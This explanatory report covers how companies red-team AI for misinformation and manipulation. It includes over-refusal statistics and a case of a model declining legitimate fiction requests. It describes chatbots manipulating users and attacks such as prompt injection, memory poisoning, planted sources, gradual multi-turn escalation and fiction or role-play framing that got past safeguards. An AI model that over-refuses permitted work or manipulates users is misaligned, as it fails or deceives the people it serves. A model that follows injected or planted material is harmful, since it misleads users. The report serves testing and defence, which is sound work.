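# How large companies red-team AI for misinformation and manipulation, and how the results are measured

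## What responsible AI teams do, and the four risks they test for

A responsible AI team sets rules for a company's AI products and checks that the products meet them. These are mostly generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, which produce text, images, audio or video on request. Most run on a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word and so can write fluently about almost anything, true or not. Before a release, testers test whether the new system will state falsehoods, help people deceive others or manipulate its users, and whether outsiders can mislead it with planted material. Much of this testing is called red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, as an adversary or an unlucky user might, to find its weaknesses.

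### Who does the work

Companies divide the work differently. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a council of senior executives, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, that oversees the programme. An Office of Responsible AI advises teams whose products could affect someone's safety, rights or life chances, and "champions" inside the product groups help engineers apply the rules daily. The AI Red Team is separate from the people who build the technology. According to Ray's 2024 Microsoft article, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, the red team passes any problems it finds to a measurement team, which works out how much of a threat they pose, and other groups then deal with them.

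Microsoft's red team tests only some of the AI products and features the company releases. Microsoft's staff reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, while the red team ran a little over 100 operations in 2025. The periods differ, and one operation may cover several features, but most releases must have gone out without red-team testing. Microsoft reserves the red team for new and high-impact systems, and the product groups assess the rest.

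Anthropic, the developer of Claude, puts nearly all of these staff in one Safeguards team. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists the team's functions as policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The policy staff write the rules on what people may do with Claude. The threat-intelligence staff investigate real misuse after a model is released, whereas red teamers have to imagine how an attacker would behave. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the investigators look for suspicious activity, try to work out who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards.

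When testers find a fault, the company can fix it in several ways. It can give the model more safety training, which rewards acceptable answers, such as declining to write a fake news story, so that the behaviour becomes part of the model. It can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company running the product places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can also make changes outside the model. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to learn when Claude might give out-of-date information, then added a banner that directed people with election questions to authoritative sources.

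Company reports describe how red teaming is supposed to work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) asked 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it about how it goes in practice. The participants included in-house and outsourced red teamers, engineers who did red teaming among other tasks, product managers and university researchers, and more than half had under a year's experience. They described red teamers with little standing in their organisations, and risks to vulnerable users that nobody noticed until after release. The researchers attributed much of this to organisations resisting the work or carrying on as before. The sample is small, and the researchers found it partly through personal contacts, so the study cannot show what happens inside Microsoft or Google. It does suggest that even a formal red team may have rather little influence on the product.

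### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red team" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army took up in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would. By the 1990s, organisations were hiring "tiger teams" to test their own defences.

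*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending red-teaming to AI, and asked what skills it takes to undermine an AI system and how many people have them. That year, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed Microsoft's AI Red Team out of cybersecurity experts. Meanwhile, another Microsoft researcher, Forough Poursabzi, was leading studies of harms that occur without an attacker, because of flaws that training and evaluation had missed. The two groups merged and recruited a linguist, a neuroscientist and a national security specialist, among others. This changed the job. Security testers can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but people testing for misinformation have to judge whether an answer is true, whether it misleads, and whether that matters, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree.

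The term spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year DEF CON, a hacker conference, had hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared that event with five company exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on an earlier model called Gopher, and two by Anthropic on versions of Claude. Some exercises had one round and others had several, and the testers included invited specialists, crowdworkers and other language models. The organisers published examples of harmful outputs from only three of the six exercises, although Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one of its own.

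Definitions of red teaming also differed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the order is no longer in force. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives nearly the opposite definition, "unstructured, adversarial testing". Google also reports that its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. That figure can't be reliably compared with Microsoft's 100 operations, because an exercise at one company may differ from an operation at the other. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming can be valuable, but they think that offering it as the answer to every worry about AI safety comes close to "security theater".

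### Falsehood, persuasion and manipulation

A 2017 report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, summarized on the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* page, classifies false information by the motive of whoever shares it. Misinformation is false information shared without meaning harm, and disinformation is false information knowingly shared to cause harm. This scheme is awkward to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election has no motive that anyone can readily inspect. It works better to use "misinformation" for any false or misleading information, whatever the intent, and "disinformation" for the kind that someone spreads in order to deceive. Telling a neighbour that the polls close at six when they close at eight is misinformation, and it is also disinformation if the speaker knows the right time and hopes the neighbour will miss the vote.

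An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion by deceptive means such as fake personas. For example, a property developer might pay an agency to invent forty local residents who support a new car park. Wanless and Pamment (2019), in *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?*, observe that the field has no common terminology. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* applies the term to any organised attempt to affect an audience toward a specific aim, including attempts by advertisers and celebrities. Under the narrower definition given first, an operation need not make false claims about its subject. Everything the forty residents post about parking may be true, so a fact-checker would find no errors even though the residents are fake.

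Persuasion is broader still and covers any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, such as talking a friend into seeing a dentist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by Google DeepMind researchers, divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which instils a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but playing on someone's fear or guilt can also be manipulative, even without a false statement.

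El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach. A coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise is using rational persuasion, while one who shames a client about their body is manipulating them. A coach may well do both in the same session. They admit that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, which makes transcripts hard to score. But their definition depends on an output's likely effect on the reader, so testers can apply it without first deciding whether a language model intends anything.

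Google DeepMind's researchers kept the distinction when they built experiments on human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds that manipulation can do harm in two ways. It always does "process harm", because it undermines a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds. It does "outcome harm" only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change against their own interests. Rational persuasion can also turn out badly, so the objection to manipulation is partly about the method. For example, good arguments might convince someone to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

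### The four risks

**The model tells falsehoods to a user who asks in good faith.** For example, someone asks when voter registration closes and gets a confident, wrong date. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists this as "confabulation", more commonly called hallucination, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It happens because models predict likely words. This often produces true sentences, because true sentences are common in the training text, but it doesn't guarantee them. An answer can also be out of date. Testers who only think like attackers may miss the problem, because no attacker is involved. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* advises companies to recruit some ordinary users as well.

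**A user gets the model to make deceptive material.** Here the user wants the falsehood, perhaps a fake news report or a batch of posts from invented voters. NIST puts this under "information integrity" and suggests classing it as misuse by humans, and confabulation as a malfunction. The two need different remedies. Making a model more accurate and fluent helps the person with the registration question, but the fluency, at least, also helps the propagandist. To prevent misuse, the company needs the model to refuse the propagandist without also refusing a novelist or teacher whose request looks much the same.

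**The model manipulates the person it is talking to.** A shopping assistant might play on a customer's anxieties to close a sale, or a companion app might make a lonely user feel guilty for logging off. The business that deployed the model may have told it to do this, or the behaviour may appear without anyone asking for it. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons to treat chatbots differently from older kinds of propaganda. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, it can influence someone over a long conversation in steps too small to notice, and people review only a small fraction of the conversations between models and users.

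**Outsiders manipulate the model through planted material.** Many chatbots now search the web, read documents and keep notes on past conversations, and outsiders can exploit all three. A planted source is material that someone publishes so that an AI system will find and repeat it, such as a made-up news site full of false stories about a candidate. Prompt injection is a related attack in which the page or document hides instructions to the model. Microsoft's red team also works on "memory poisoning", in which an attacker gets a system to store false information for later use. Microsoft's spotlighting technique helps a model tell trusted content from untrusted content. This should help against hidden instructions, but it probably does less against a planted news story, because the story contains false claims rather than instructions.

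"Model manipulation" can mean either of these last two risks, and the companies use the word "manipulation" both ways. Google's report describes protecting its systems against "adversarial manipulation", where the target is the model, and evaluating "harmful manipulation", where the target is a person. Microsoft's report also uses the word in both senses. A statement that a company "tests for manipulation" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the target is the model or a person.

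The risks also make one another worse. A propagandist can use one chatbot to write false stories, publish them as planted sources, and wait for a second chatbot to repeat them to someone who asked in good faith. The second chatbot could repeat them even if its developer had trained it perfectly to refuse requests for disinformation.

### Finding failures, counting them and watching for them

Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but it is a poor guide to how common the failure is. Microsoft's planning guide warns against using individual examples to measure how widespread a harm is. One reason is that red teamers seek out failures. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. The number of failures found in such a session can therefore depend as much on the testers' choices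 and available time as on the model's weaknesses.

Testers use systematic measurement to estimate how often a system fails. They choose a set of requests in advance, run all of them, and score every answer by the same rule. If they ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about voting and it gets 12 wrong, the error rate is 1.2 per cent. They can ask next month's version the same questions to see whether it has improved. But the error rate may be quite different for real users if they ask more obscure questions or ask them in Spanish. Microsoft recommends a round of manual red teaming before any measurement, because testers need to find out what goes wrong before they can decide what to count.

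Monitoring begins after release and tracks how people use the system. It can reveal patterns that no single test would. One request for a short post about a local tax is unremarkable, but five hundred of them in forty different voices look like an influence operation. Anthropic's staff use software that summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries together, partly to catch automated influence operations. Methods for monitoring are less established than those for testing before release. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to catalogue the gaps and open questions in monitoring deployed systems, and its contributors repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods. A developer can also see far more of what happens inside its own product than of what happens to text after a user posts it elsewhere.

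## How a red-team exercise is planned and carried out

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, divides a red-team exercise into four stages: planning it, running it, analysing the results and acting on them. Testers first describe the product and its users, list the people who might cause harm and the harms they might cause, and write scenarios. They then probe the product by hand, use software to repeat the probing at scale, and record each fault and its severity. Once the faults are fixed, they test the product again.

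Suppose a company plans to launch Lantern, a search chatbot, one month before a national election. Lantern searches the web and answers in a short paragraph with links. The country has twelve regions, each with its own voter registration deadline, and some voters mainly speak a minority language.

Lantern would have to start testing about three months before the vote, when some candidates may not have declared and the rumours of the final week have not yet appeared. Ofcom estimated that a fictional exercise, in which a social media service tests a chatbot for eating-disorder content, would take twelve people a total of 143 person-days. An AI specialist works on every phase for a total of 38 days, so the exercise would last nearly eight working weeks if the phases follow one another. The estimate excludes fixing any problems. Ofcom also learned that exercises by Google's AI Red Team typically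 last between six weeks and three months.

### Working back from the harm

Testers begin with the design documents, records of past incidents and anything the model's developer will tell them about earlier tests. They then write down what the product can do, who will use it and which harms to look for. Sometimes they find a fault before anyone types a question. For example, Lantern's testers might learn that its index of web pages refreshes every three days, so it could send voters to the old address of a polling station that moved the day before.

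In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues draw eight lessons from the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team. They advise testers to start with the possible consequences and work backwards to what could cause them. The consequences depend heavily on how the model is used. A model that invents details does little damage as a creative-writing assistant but could do a great deal when it summarizes patient records.

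The team describes each problem with what it calls an ontology, a fixed set of headings. The system is the whole product under test, including any search engine or database around the model. The actor is the person whom the testers imitate. Tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attack in increasing detail, from its broad stages down to the exact steps. The weakness is the fault that lets the attack work, and the impact is the damage that follows. Here are the headings applied to two of Lantern's risks:

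| Heading | A voter's honest question | A planted story |
|---|---|---|
| System | Lantern and its web search | Lantern and its web search |
| Actor | A first-time voter | A political operative posing as a local news site |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | None: the voter asks a plain question | Publishing a false story where Lantern will find it |
| Weakness | The search ranks an old page above the current one | Lantern gives an unknown site the same weight as an established one |
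| Impact | The voter misses the deadline | Readers believe a false story about a candidate |

The voter's case involves no attacker. The ontology still covers it, because the actor can be an ordinary user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it. However, most safety research assumes an attacker.

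### Writing scenarios and probing by hand

A scenario turns a harm from the list into something a tester can act out. It specifies a persona, what that person wants and what would count as a failure. Ofcom found three common types: ordinary use, deliberate misuse, and attempts to get round safety filters. Meier-Hellstern (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, distinguishes explicitly adversarial queries, which are plainly meant to produce something unsafe, from implicitly adversarial ones, which look innocent but lead to a harmful answer. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, lists health, finance and religion as subjects where innocent-looking queries can cause trouble, and voting surely belongs with them.

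The testers also have to decide what counts as a wrong answer. They can get the correct date for a registration deadline from the electoral commission. But if the question is whether a minister is corrupt, they need a written policy on disputed accusations, or two testers will score the same answer differently. Ofcom recommends settling the definitions and the score at which a model counts as unsafe.

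Testers then start probing by hand, which lets them follow up on anything surprising. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that hand-written requests often work as well as attacks computed from a model's internals, and real attackers tend to prefer them. Some effective attacks take several messages, so testers need multi-turn tests, which consist of whole conversations. These tests can also reveal errors that affect honest users and that a list of single questions would miss. For example, one of Lantern's testers asks about registration, then mentions having just moved house, and Lantern gives the deadline for the old region.

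Planted sources are hard to test because the testers can't reasonably publish a false story about a real candidate to see whether Lantern repeats it. Google has built a sandbox, a closed environment that imitates online services and current attacks, to test AI agents without putting the public web at risk. Lantern's testers could put their fake news site in a similar sandbox.

Manual probing also suits harms that nobody has written a test for yet. Microsoft's red team wanted to know whether someone could use a leading model to automate scams. The testers bypassed the model's safety training and connected it to speech software, creating a proof-of-concept system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many people it would fool, and finding out would take an experiment with human participants.

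### Forty students and one model

The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* describes a small exercise in unusual detail. In October 2023, the society (the UK's national academy of sciences) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence invited 40 postgraduate students of health and climate science to test Meta's Llama 2. Each student played two of four parts. The "Good Samaritan" spreads falsehoods by mistake, the "profiteer" for money, the "attention hacker" for the enjoyment of causing disruption, and the "coordinated influence operator" to push an agenda. Scientists helped design the challenges. For those about conspiracy theories, they suggested subjects on which data exist but public understanding or scientific agreement is lacking.

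In two hours the students submitted more than 260 responses, most of which contained apparent misinformation. Llama 2 generally resisted well-known falsehoods about COVID-19 and climate change. It did worse on specialist subjects, where some students got past its safeguards just by using technical vocabulary. Students in the three hostile roles had more success, but the Good Samaritans also found failures. When one of them asked about long COVID, the model answered that the condition did not exist. Other answers cast doubt on settled science in the same confident tone.

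The 260 responses can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the instructions told students to submit a conversation once the model had gone wrong. The students were also all in London, had no training in writing manipulative prompts, and tested only one model. The exercise does show how quickly people who know a subject can find errors that a general tester might accept. Surprisingly, after spending two hours producing misinformation in their own fields, the students said they were less worried about it.

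### Who does the probing, and what they miss

Employees know the product best and can test it before anyone outside sees it. Their main weakness is a lack of local knowledge. Microsoft accepts in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no internal team can fully supply the languages, regional understanding and specialist expertise needed to find many of the most serious failures. An employee may speak the minority language in Lantern's country without knowing which local rumours are circulating in that language. Political balance is also hard to test, because colleagues may share a view of what is neutral. A job advertisement for Google's Content Adversarial Red Team lists "neutrality issues" among the problems the team looks for.

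Subject experts can spot errors that sound plausible, but they may not know how to attack a model, and companies can afford only so much of their time. According to Ofcom, OpenAI had 50 experts test GPT-4 before its 2023 release, for 10 to 40 hours each at about $100 an hour. That comes to 500 to 2,000 hours and at most about $200,000. An election has hundreds of local contests, so a panel of that size could look at only a few.

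Companies use contractors and crowdworkers to make their red teams larger. Meta used 350 people on Llama 2, about 20 of them from an internal team, and Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour over eight months. Most crowdworkers can recognize abuse, but many would not notice a false claim about a constituency boundary. They also get tired, and one of Ofcom's interviewees said that red teamers often reach "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. Snap, which makes Snapchat, tried paying outside hackers for each fault they found. Its staff were surprised at how many of them got past the safety filters with creativity and persistence but little knowledge of AI.

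Outside firms bring methods that a company's own staff may lack, but they tend to test what the client asks them to test. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and eight more firms and government institutes with specialist knowledge. It mentions biological, chemical and cyber weapons as specialist subjects but not elections, so it is hard to tell how much outside political expertise Microsoft uses.

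Microsoft is trying to involve more outside experts in red teaming through its External Red Team Alliance, which it announced in July 2026. It has given money to 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on the research, and is building a network of specialists who can join in red teaming directly. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that one lab received $25,000, which would pay for 250 hours of work at the rate OpenAI paid its experts. That is useful for a university lab, but it won't cover testing in many languages or for many elections.

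Testing in several languages needs particular care. When Microsoft's red team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the safety training carried over surprisingly well from English to the other three. But Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less training text need more study. A model that declines a hateful request in Dutch can also still get a Dutch voting rule wrong. ActiveFence, a safety company, had experts produce more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages, with native speakers writing or translating them. For Bengali, the testers used phrases from local nationalist politics that a translator working from English would be unlikely to think of.

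### Repeating the tests at scale

Once testers have transcripts that suggest failures, they need to know how often each failure happens. Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), which it released publicly in 2024. A tester starts with an objective and some requests. PyRIT can use one language model to write variations on a request, send them to the product, and use another model to score the answers. It also includes ready-made attack strategies, some of them multi-turn. Microsoft (2024) described automation as a way to handle routine tasks and to find risky areas that need more human attention. Microsoft has since built PyRIT into a red-teaming tool for customers of Foundry, its developer platform.

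Red teams need to repeat prompts because a model can answer the same question differently each time. To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's red team sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. To test for the house-moving fault, Lantern's testers write five questions, adapt them to twelve regions and two languages, and run each of the 120 versions ten times. Of the 1,200 answers, 84 (7 per cent) are wrong. But 66 of those errors are in the minority language, where the error rate is 11 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the main language.

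Google's adversarial testing depends more on prepared sets of queries. As Meier-Hellstern describes it, testers draw on a central store of prompts matched to particular uses and policies, and language models generate more to cover different cultures and regions. Community groups suggest problems staff might have missed. At first, human raters scored all the answers, but they were slow, and they were inconsistent because Google lacked standard definitions of safety. Google then wrote clearer guidelines, introduced LLM judges (language models that score other models' outputs), and sent the difficult cases to human experts.

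Google also separates the developers' own tests from "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the development team runs at major milestones. That group gives only general findings to the people training the model, presumably so that they can't train it to pass the test. Specialist red teams work separately from both. Microsoft's red team likewise leaves the standard benchmarks to partner teams. The two companies' methods are therefore more alike than their terms suggest. Ofcom would call its fictional exercise, with 10,000 prompts mostly generated by a language model, red teaming, but Google could equally call it adversarial testing.

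An AI tester that writes questions from its training data will probably miss a boundary change made last month. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that LLM judges work well for simple tasks such as identifying hate speech, but less well in specialized fields. So Lantern's testers still need someone who knows the election rules to check a sample of the scores.

### Severity, repair and retesting

Testers now have to turn transcripts and counts into a ranked list of faults. Bullwinkel and colleagues call responsible AI harms, their term for harmful content as opposed to security breaches, "pervasive but difficult to measure". Failures are hard to count, and it is hard to agree on what is harmful. Testers also seldom know why a prompt succeeded, so they can't predict which others would. Security faults are usually easier to deal with. When the red team found that an outdated component in a video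 tool could give attackers access to internal systems, the product's developers updated the component and isolated it. When a language model gets deadlines wrong, developers can't fix it by replacing a component.

A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden result. Ofcom suggests breaking it down by type of content and method of attack, so the company knows what to fix. Some testers also grade responses more finely than "safe" or "unsafe". ActiveFence separates a refusal from a failure to understand the request, because a model that failed to understand might comply after an upgrade.

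The attack success rate is a poor guide to severity, and it doesn't cover honest questions. Microsoft's published severity ratings for AI flaws treat content separately from security. Lantern's testers might reasonably rank the house-moving error first, since it needs no attacker and could keep someone from voting. The planted story might come second. A batch of deceptive posts that took an hour of repeated prompting to get might come third, although it would move up if the testers found that a script could do the prompting.

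At Microsoft, the product teams are responsible for repairs. Lantern's developers decide to take every registration deadline directly from the electoral commission. Experts told Ofcom that companies can find repairs difficult, and that some skip them because they are eager to launch. One said that a firm is less likely to act on a fault that appears only after a long conversation, such as one with more than 20 exchanges. This makes sense for ordinary users, who rarely have such long conversations, but an influence operator might have them.

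Microsoft's account of its image generator MAI-Image-1 describes several rounds of red-teaming. Testers first tried the model without external safeguards, then with filters on both requests and pictures. They added detectors for the cases that got through and ran a public benchmark. After a final review focused on child safety, the team made the filters stricter and accepted that they would block some harmless pictures. The testing focused on violence, nudity and child safety. The account does not list fake political pictures among these risks, although the model was built to produce realistic images.

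Retesting starts with the old failures. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a tool built on PyRIT that lets engineers save a red-team finding as an automatic test and run it whenever they change the product. Because answers vary, engineers can require a safe result in a set share of runs, such as the 80 per cent in Microsoft's example. That would be far too low for Lantern, since one voter in five could still get the wrong deadline. RAMPART is most developed for testing hidden instructions in documents and emails, so engineers would have to write more of the tests for false claims themselves.

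Lantern's testers rerun their 1,200 questions and find six errors, down from 84. They also try new questions, in case the repair worked only on the old ones. They discover that Lantern now sends people to the electoral commission when they ask how a candidate voted on housing. The developers fix that too, and the testers start another round. Bullwinkel and colleagues call these "break-fix cycles" and don't expect them to end, because a repair can create new faults and attackers change their methods.

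A company can also find faults by releasing a product gradually. Microsoft gave some customers Copilot Cowork, an office assistant, in late March 2026 and released it generally in June. Lantern has only a month before the vote, and registration may close sooner, so the company would need to hear about errors quickly, but outsiders may struggle to report them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only 16 per cent of vendors specified which AI problems they would accept reports about. Another 44 per cent didn't mention AI, and 39 per cent either dismissed such reports or had no channel for them. The vendors concentrated on technical flaws, while most observed incidents concerned content.

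## Tests of whether a model refuses to make disinformation

To test whether a model will make disinformation, testers have to decide which requests it should decline, then find out whether it declines those and answers the rest. Lantern's testers could check a registration deadline with the electoral commission, but they have no similar source to check when someone asks Lantern for twenty posts about a candidate in twenty different voices. That person may be running an influence operation or writing a play.

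### Building the test

Testers usually start from the company's usage policy. Anthropic's, for example, bans deceptive political campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence politics, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about how to vote. The testers write requests that would break these rules, send them to the model, and have a person or an LLM judge score each reply.

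The score therefore depends on the policy as well as the model. Anthropic's tests treat creating campaign content as legitimate, but OpenAI prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). A request for several hundred versions of a truthful leaflet might count as harmful in one company's test and legitimate in the other's. Their scores wouldn't then be comparable, even if neither company is wrong.

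A score on harmful requests alone is also easy to inflate, because a model that refuses everything never helps a propagandist. Testers therefore pair the harmful requests with legitimate ones on similar subjects and calculate two rates:

Harmless rate = harmful requests handled acceptably ÷ all harmful requests

Over-refusal rate = legitimate requests declined ÷ all legitimate requests

Suppose Lantern's testers send it 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. It handles 291 of the harmful requests acceptably and declines six of the legitimate ones, so its harmless rate is 97 per cent and its over-refusal rate is 2 per cent. The developers then build a version that refuses every request. Its harmless rate and over-refusal rate are both 100 per cent, and only the over-refusal rate shows that the product is useless. A model that complies with every request would score zero on both.

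Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on tests and risks published with the model, counts a reply as harmless if it did not facilitate the requested harm. The model can therefore steer the user towards something safer instead of refusing. A refusal can also reveal too much. Opus 5 sometimes explained at such length why it wouldn't help with coordinated fake posting that a user could have learned how platforms detect such posts.

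Making a model more cautious tends to raise both its harmless rate and its over-refusal rate. Anthropic's general refusal test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The company runs it through the API, which other developers use to build Claude into their products, and again on Claude.ai, its consumer app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. With those instructions, Opus 5's harmless rate rose from 96.34 to 98.54 per cent and its over-refusal rate from 0.09 to 0.47 per cent. Of the four models tested on Claude.ai, Claude Sonnet 5 had both the highest harmless rate, 99.20 per cent, and the highest over-refusal rate, 1.54 per cent. Better training can raise the harmless rate while lowering the over-refusal rate. Through the API, Claude Fable 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 on both measures.

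Even a 1 per cent over-refusal rate matters, because far more people make legitimate requests than harmful ones. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.51 per cent of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 per cent broke the company's election policies. There were therefore roughly 250 election conversations for every violation, so a model that wrongly refused 1 per cent of the legitimate ones would turn away two or three honest people for each person trying to misuse it. The ratio is rough because 0.002 per cent of even the whole sample is only five conversations.

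Over-refusal would also affect more people as the vote approached. On Election Day, more than 5 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the earlier share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue.

### Anthropic's election tests

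Anthropic's election test applies the same method to 600 prompts, which the company based on patterns in real use. Half are harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign content or resources for civic participation.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) combines the results for two earlier models into a single figure. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100 per cent of the 600 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent, which is about one mistake. A model that refused everything would score 50 per cent, so this figure is harder to inflate than the harmless rate. But refusing a teacher lowers it as much as helping a propagandist does. The system card for Opus 5, published in July 2026, gives the two rates separately.

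These are the results for five models. The first two columns cover single prompts sent through the API, and the last two show the share of whole conversations each model handled appropriately.

| Model | Harmless rate | Over-refusal rate | Conversations, API | Conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0.17% | 91% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% | 91% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.33% | 0% | 88% | 91% |
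| Claude Mythos 5 | 100% | 0% | 93% | Not offered |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 0.33% | 90% | 93% |

The single prompts are now too easy to reveal differences between these models. Four of the five made no mistakes on the harmful set, and Fable 5's score is equivalent to two mistakes in 300. Anthropic therefore introduced a multi-turn test alongside Opus 5. It has twelve scenarios, each run ten times with different personas and conversation lengths, for 120 conversations in total. In one scenario, the user wants to target voters by their psychological traits. In others, the user wants code to help clone an elected official's voice, or wants to package made-up election claims so that they spread.

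For Anthropic's multi-turn tests, its policy experts describe an imaginary user, including the person's aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then writes that user's messages. In the election scenarios, the user asks for a little more at each step. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Opus 5 passed 91 per cent of the 120 conversations, failing about 11.

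Part of the gap between 100 and 91 per cent may arise because one bad reply fails the whole conversation. If a model had a 99 per cent chance of handling each message properly, and its replies were independent, it would get through a ten-message conversation without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). In practice the replies are not independent, since a model that has agreed to one step may treat the next as more of the same work.

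A user can also hide the purpose of a request by escalating gradually. They might begin with a reasonable question about what worries first-time voters, and only later ask for messages that use those worries to keep them from voting. Anthropic's experts found a related weakness in Opus 5. Across several kinds of harm, many of the model's failures came when a user presented the request as a mock-up, fiction or role-play.

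The two tests also contain different material. The single prompts follow patterns in real use, while the simulated users are designed to persist, in scenarios chosen by experts. Some of the nine-point gap may come from harder requests, but the figures don't show how much. Anthropic could find out by giving a model the same request twice, once in a single message and once in stages.

Opus 5 scored 91 per cent in these conversations with or without the system prompt. In Anthropic's conversations about suicide and self-harm, by contrast, the system prompt raised the score from 69 to 90 per cent. Before the release, Anthropic had added specific instructions on that subject to the prompt, such as not to name methods of self-harm. It is probably harder to write a standing instruction for recognising when an ordinary-looking political request has become part of a deceptive campaign.

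The multi-turn test also has no published over-refusal rate. All twelve scenarios involve possible violations, so a model that refused requests in every long political conversation could score very well. In one case Anthropic describes, Opus 5 declined to write fictional people's reactions to a debate, on the grounds that they could serve as templates for astroturfing (faking support from ordinary citizens). The company considers this an improvement on Opus 4.8, and it may be, but a novelist or a media studies teacher could reasonably ask for the same thing. Adding legitimate conversations to the test would show how often the model refuses such requests.

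Later models have not clearly improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, reports that the model scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on elections, though within the margin of error, and did worse in a separate set of conversations about influence operations. In April, Anthropic had reported that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 90 and 94 per cent of the time in simulated influence-operation conversations. The tests may have changed since then, so the scores don't form a reliable trend.

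A real operator can also divide a campaign into requests that look legitimate. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in news outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write the stories (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). People often ask chatbots to draft articles and invent characters, so a model that refused such requests would have a very high over-refusal rate. Developers therefore depend on monitoring to catch this sort of campaign. Anthropic separately tests whether AI agents can run whole campaigns.

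### Treating political sides equally

A low over-refusal rate can hide political bias. If Lantern wrongly refuses three of 300 legitimate requests, its rate is only 1 per cent, but all three requests might come from supporters of the same party.

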